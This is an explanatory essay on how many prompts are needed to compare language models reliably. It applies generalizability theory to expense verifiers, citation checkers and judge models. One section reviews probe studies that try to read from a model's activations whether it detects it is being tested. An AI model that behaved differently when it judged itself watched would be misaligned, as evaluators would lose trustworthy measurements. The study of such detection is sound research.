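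Untested phrasings can affect results as much as untested features. In a separate part of their study, Awuni and colleagues wrote the follow-ups in the African languages themselves. Qwen3-8B adopted the wrong answer in 70.8% of 48 cases when the follow-up used the original assertion in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana, but in 4.2% when it used a paraphrase.

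## How many prompts a comparison of models needs

The finance department can't test every phrasing it would have accepted, but it can treat the ones it tests as a sample and estimate how well the result would carry over to the others. Psychologists faced the same problem with words long before anyone prompted a language model.

### Words as a sample

Suppose an experiment finds that people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. If the researchers treat only the readers as a sample, a significant result means that people in general read these 20 nouns faster than these 20 verbs. It isn't evidence about nouns and verbs in general, because the chosen nouns may happen to be shorter or more common, and testing more readers wouldn't change that.

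In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) write that earlier work by Coleman prompted Clark's argument, and that because nobody could list all possible sentences, researchers have to model their materials as a random sample, just as they do their participants.

Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this kind in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that treated only the participants or only the words as a sample found nonexistent effects at no less than ten times the intended rate.

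Prompts are language materials too, so an evaluator who compares five models on 10,000 claims with one prompt has a large sample of claims but a sample of only one prompt.

### Where the differences in scores come from

*Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, handles several samples at once. It divides measurement error by source, while classical test theory has a single term for all of it (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025).

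Suppose an evaluator tests several models on every combination of $k$ prompts and $n$ items. The score of model $m$ with prompt $p$ on item $i$ is

$$X_{mpi}=\mu+\nu_m+\nu_p+\nu_i+\nu_{mp}+\nu_{mi}+\nu_{pi}+\nu_{mpi}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and the other terms are the main effects and interactions of models, prompts and items. The variance of each term is a *variance component*. The table gives fictitious components for a set of expense verifiers, in squared percentage points.

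| Component | What varies | Size |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma^2_m$ | Some models are more accurate than others | 16 |
| $\sigma^2_p$ | Some prompts work better for every model | 25 |
| $\sigma^2_i$ | Some claims are easier for every model | 500 |
| $\sigma^2_{mp}$ | Some prompts suit particular models | 9 |
| $\sigma^2_{mi}$ | Some claims suit particular models | 200 |
| $\sigma^2_{pi}$ | Some prompts help with particular claims | 50 |
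| $\sigma^2_{mpi}$ | Everything else, including chance between runs | 800 |

They add up to 1,600, which is the variance of single verdicts when 80% of them are right.

A prompt that costs every model five points leaves the ranking alone but changes every score. The theory therefore has two coefficients, both between 0 and 1. The *relative coefficient* $E\rho^2$ measures how well the differences between models would hold up with new prompts and items:

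$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m+\sigma^2_\delta},\qquad \sigma^2_\delta=\frac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{mpi}}{kn}.$$

The *absolute coefficient* $\Phi$ measures how well the scores themselves would hold up, so it also counts the effects that all models share:

$$\Phi=\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m+\sigma^2_\Delta},\qquad \sigma^2_\Delta=\sigma^2_\delta+\frac{\sigma^2_p}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2_i}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{pi}}{kn}.$$

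As the number of items $n$ grows, every term divided by $n$ shrinks toward zero, but $\sigma^2_{mp}/k$ stays the same. With one prompt, the relative coefficient in the example therefore can't exceed $16/(16+9)=0.64$, however many claims the department collects.

The last column of the next table gives $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_\delta}$. If two models were equally good, the measured gap between them would exceed this value by chance only 5% of the time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) calls it the minimum detectable difference, although a test would detect a true gap of exactly that size only about half the time.

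| Prompts | Claims | Verdicts per model | $E\rho^2$ | $\Phi$ | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 12.1 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 8.8 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 8.4 points |
| 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 5.3 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 3.0 points |

Ten prompts with 100 claims give a more reliable ranking than one prompt with 10,000 claims, at a tenth of the cost. Beyond a handful of prompts, though, there is little to gain without more claims. For a budget of $N=kn$ verdicts per model, $\sigma^2_\delta$ is smallest when

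$$k=\sqrt{N\,\sigma^2_{mp}/\sigma^2_{mi}},$$

which is about 7 prompts for 1,000 verdicts and 21 for 10,000.

Collecting more claims with only one prompt can make a wrong conclusion more likely. Evaluators usually calculate margins of error from the claims alone, so the margin shrinks around the gap between the models on that one prompt. That gap is usually not zero, even when the models are equally good on average over all acceptable prompts. With the components above, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level would show a significant difference between two such models in 16% of experiments with 100 claims, 54% with 1,000 and 84% with 10,000.

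*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found the same effect in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two model answers is better. Language models judged the same pairs of answers under five prompts. The study calculated 95% margins from one judge with one prompt and checked how often they contained the average over all judges and prompts. They did so reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

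### A measure that depended on the prompt

The most extreme published example concerns activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text, rather than verdicts. Several research groups have tried to determine from a model's activations whether it detects that it is being tested. They average the activations on prompts that announce an evaluation, average those on prompts that describe ordinary use, and take the difference. The result is a direction in the space of activations, and the score is how well that direction separates a new set of test-like texts from ordinary requests. Two groups then asked whether larger models score higher, and got opposite answers.

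Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary use, and paired each evaluation description with each ordinary-use description around identical task texts. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs and negative for 15. For one evaluation description, the correlation was +0.94 when the ordinary-use description was of an agent halfway through a job, and −0.82 when it was of a private chat.

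Correlations over four models scatter widely by chance, so the change of sign proves little. Noël calculates that under pure noise, every evaluation description would produce both signs 83% of the time. Noël also split the test items into halves and calculated, in each half, how steeply the score rose or fell with model size for each pair of descriptions. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78, which is stronger evidence than the change of sign.

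The model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. A share that small does not by itself rule out a reliable comparison. In the expense example, the model accounts for only 1% of the variance in single verdicts, yet ten prompts and 1,000 claims still give a coefficient of 0.93. The relative coefficient is more informative, and with one pair of descriptions it was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompts with the existing items would raise it to 0.541.

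Even 0.541 is below the usual target of 0.80. Noël estimates that nine prompts would be enough if the models differed as much as the published scores suggest. With the measured differences, no number of prompts would be enough without more items. The coefficients imply that even with seven times as many items, the comparison would still need several hundred prompts.

These estimates are very rough because they rest on four models. Noël repeated the experiment on two other model families and got one-prompt coefficients of 0.067 for Qwen3 and 0.263 for OLMo-2. With ten prompts, the OLMo-2 coefficient would reach 0.80. In every family, the model-by-prompt interaction was larger than the difference between models, but its size varied too much between families to be applied to another measure, let alone to verification.

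### Citation checkers whose order held

The nearest evidence on verdicts comes from *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), which tested how well models detect faulty references in scientific papers, such as citations of papers that don't exist. In one experiment, four models judged 150 references, 81 faulty and 69 sound, under four prompts. The table gives the false acceptance rate followed by the false rejection rate, in percent, excluding the references on which a model answered "uncertain".

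| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.1 / 12.1 | 8.6 / 58.0 | 2.5 / 89.9 | 53.1 / 13.0 |
| No list of error types | 25.6 / 10.1 | 19.8 / 42.0 | 6.2 / 76.8 | 63.0 / 8.7 |
| Encourages "uncertain" | 33.3 / 1.5 | 20.0 / 25.0 | 12.8 / 60.0 | 61.7 / 8.7 |
| Shortened | 24.1 / 7.4 | 28.0 / 21.2 | 11.1 / 66.7 | 67.9 / 10.1 |

Kim and colleagues report that wording moved false rejection by 10 to 37 points. That range holds for three of the models, but Gemini's rate moved by only about 4 points. Every alternative prompt made every model more lenient, with less false rejection and more false acceptance, so much of the movement is a shift in threshold. Sonnet's $d'$ was about 2.5 with the standard prompt and 2.6 with the prompt that encouraged "uncertain", even though its false rejection rate fell from 12.1% to 1.5%.

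The order of the models hardly changed. The average rank correlation between prompts was 0.90, whether Kim and colleagues ranked the models by false rejection, by the share of faulty references caught or by F1. With four models, an average of 0.90 means that three prompts gave the same order and the fourth swapped two neighbours. For false rejection, the neighbours were Sonnet and Gemini, which were only about a point apart under the standard prompt. (The paper mentions only a swap in F1, but its table shows one for each measure.)

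Applying the formulas to the 16 false rejection rates gives a relative coefficient of 0.94 and an absolute coefficient of 0.88 for a single prompt. Both treat the 150 references as fixed, so they measure only how well the result carries over to other prompts. The interaction between model and prompt was sizable, with a standard deviation of about 8 points including chance, but the standard deviation of the models' own rates was about 30. The 66-point gap between DeepSeek and Sonnet remains under considerable rewording of the prompt, but the gap between Sonnet and Gemini does not. Someone choosing a verifier is more likely to be undecided between two models as close as Sonnet and Gemini.

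A stable ranking of models is also of limited use to a conference that has to act on the verdicts. Someone has to check every flagged reference by hand, so the conference needs to know a model's error rates, which depend on the prompt. Suppose 20 of 1,000 submitted references are fabricated. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.1 would catch about 18 of them and flag 568 sound references. With the shortened prompt, it would catch 14 and flag 208.

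### Which prompts are interchangeable

All of these calculations assume that the prompts ask for the same thing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using models to rate language learners' writing, treats a prompt that adds a criterion as a different instrument rather than a new wording. It recommends fixing the rating scale and its definitions first, then varying only features that should not matter, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent before collecting ratings. Nearly identical prompts are also a problem because they make the results look more stable than they are.

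*Hidden Measurement Error* requires the task, the inserted material, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring to stay the same across prompts, but Kishore lists the output format among the features to vary. One of the tests in *Hidden Measurement Error* is a good argument for the stricter rule. On this multiple-choice test, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% over four prompts, and differences between prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth prompt had left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers ran on until the software cut them off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised that share to 70%. An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of format should test it as a separate factor.

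By either standard, the four citation prompts are not interchangeable. One drops the list of error types and another encourages a third answer. These two prompts lowered GPT-5.1's false rejection rate by 16 and 33 points, which may be partly because they changed the task. Changing the definition of a fault can also reorder the tools. Some of the faulty references cite a real paper but get a detail wrong, such as the conference. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on such references as false accusations, 16 of 20 tools and set-ups changed rank and a different one came first. Conferences also disagree about what counts as a hallucinated reference. Under ICML's instructions, a wrong venue is not enough, while ICLR's definition includes egregiously wrong details.

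The choice of which judges or prompts to include can matter more than the amount of data. Anand applied the same algebra to judge models instead of prompts, using questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks. With nine judges, including three too outdated for anyone to choose for this job today, the coefficient for a single judge could never exceed 0.60. With only the six current judges, the limit was 0.80. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing which judges the evaluator would have accepted, and the same is true of figures for prompts.

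### Nobody drew the prompts at random

The formulas treat prompts as random draws, but evaluators write them deliberately. Their prompts may exaggerate the effect of wording if they are deliberately varied, or understate it if they are cautious paraphrases. Psychologists raised a similar objection to Clark. In lecture slides, Schuurman (2011) summarises Raaijmakers's argument that researchers often match their words carefully across conditions instead of drawing them at random. According to this argument, matching makes differences between words mostly cancel out, so a test that treats only the participants as a sample is enough.

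Similarly, when every model gets the same prompts, any effect a prompt has on all models equally cancels out of the comparison, but the model-by-prompt interaction does not. Raaijmakers's argument therefore addresses only part of the problem.

Noël concedes that the 36 combinations are a designed set, but replies that both published correlations fall within the range they produced. This defence is weak because the range covers nearly every possible correlation, so almost any published result would have fallen inside it. Noël's prompts also describe different situations, such as a safety test and a public leaderboard, so it is debatable whether they are versions of one prompt.

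An evaluator who treats the prompts as fixed can draw conclusions only about those prompts. That may be enough. If the finance department will use one of four approved prompts, it can test all four and has no others to generalise to. But a claim about "the model" also covers untested prompts, and an estimate from an imperfect sample of prompts supports it better than an unstated assumption that the others would make no difference.

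The department can also make its sample of prompts less arbitrary. Sclar and colleagues drew layouts at random from a set of formatting rules. For wording, the department could give ten colleagues the travel policy and the same task description, and ask each to write a prompt independently. A second person would check that the correct verdicts are the same under all ten. The results would apply to prompts that such colleagues write, which is close to what the department wants to know.

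### Six to ten, after a trial run

Kishore recommends six to ten checked wordings because a spread estimated from only a few is very uncertain. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation is between 0.6 and 3.7 times the estimate with four prompts, between 0.6 and 2.5 times with six, and between 0.7 and 1.8 times with ten.

Kishore's worked example also compares ways to allocate a fixed number of calls. It measures differences between the rated texts, so the models count as raters. One run of one prompt on one model gave a coefficient of 0.74, and five runs raised it only to 0.78. Four calls spread over two prompts and two models gave 0.88. The data are simulated, so these figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about real models.

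*Hidden Measurement Error* recommends a small trial run to find out where the variance lies, since this differed a lot between its own cases. On a safety benchmark, the choice of judge model accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. On the multiple-choice test, the budget was best spent on adding questions first, and prompts only after the questions ran out.

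For two models, the department doesn't need the coefficients. It can calculate the gap under each prompt and treat the gaps as a sample. Suppose Model A's lead over Model B under five phrasings is 6, 1, 4, −2 and 6 points. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 3.5, so with a multiplier of 2.78 for a sample of five, the 95% margin is

$$2.78\times\frac{3.5}{\sqrt5}\approx4.3.$$

A lead of 3 points with a margin of error of 4.3 doesn't settle which model is better. With the same mean and spread, eight phrasings would bring the margin just below 3. This margin accounts only for variation between phrasings on the same claims, and testing on new claims would widen it.

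Improving the prompt sometimes takes less work than averaging over more prompts. When Anand replaced a general rating instruction with MT-Bench's template, rating scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed to reach 0.80 fell from 18 to 3. If the finance department's models differ mainly in how they treat missing receipts, adding a sentence that states the rule may remove more of the interaction than averaging over ten phrasings that omit it.

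Adding prompts doesn't remove an error that all of them share, so ratings can have a high coefficient and still be wrong. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons, using several prompting methods, and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils went on to learn. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error, and most of the rest was common to the models.

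### What to publish with each claim

An evaluator who makes only a narrow claim needs far fewer prompts than one who speaks of a model's ability in general.

| Claim | What readers need |
|---|---|
| The model works with this prompt | The full prompt, the model version and date, and both error rates |
| It works with some prompt | The best prompt, how many others the evaluator tried, and both error rates on fresh items |
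| It works on average over acceptable prompts | All the prompts and how someone checked that they were equivalent, the mean and spread of both error rates, and a margin that counts prompts as a sample |
| It works with every acceptable prompt | The same, plus the worst value of each error rate and the prompt that produced it |
| A is better than B on average | The gap under every prompt, and the mean gap with its margin |
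| A is better than B with every acceptable prompt | The smallest gap, and the number of prompts |

Every row about a single model should include both error rates, because rewording the prompt can raise one and lower the other, as it did for the citation checkers. A comparison should also include both rates for each model.

The date matters because companies change their models without changing the names. With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of sound references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Its F1 score went from slightly above Sonnet 4.6's to slightly below.

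Luck partly explains both the lowest and the highest scores in a set of prompts, so an evaluator should run the worst prompt again on fresh items before publishing its score.

A sample can't prove a claim about every prompt, but it can limit the share of exceptions. If $k$ randomly drawn prompts all pass, then with 95% confidence the share of acceptable prompts that would fail is at most

$$1-0.05^{1/k}.$$

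If the finance department tests ten colleagues' prompts and every one reaches the pass mark, as many as 26% of the prompts that other colleagues might write could still fall short. Bringing that figure below 5% takes 59 prompts, all of which must pass.
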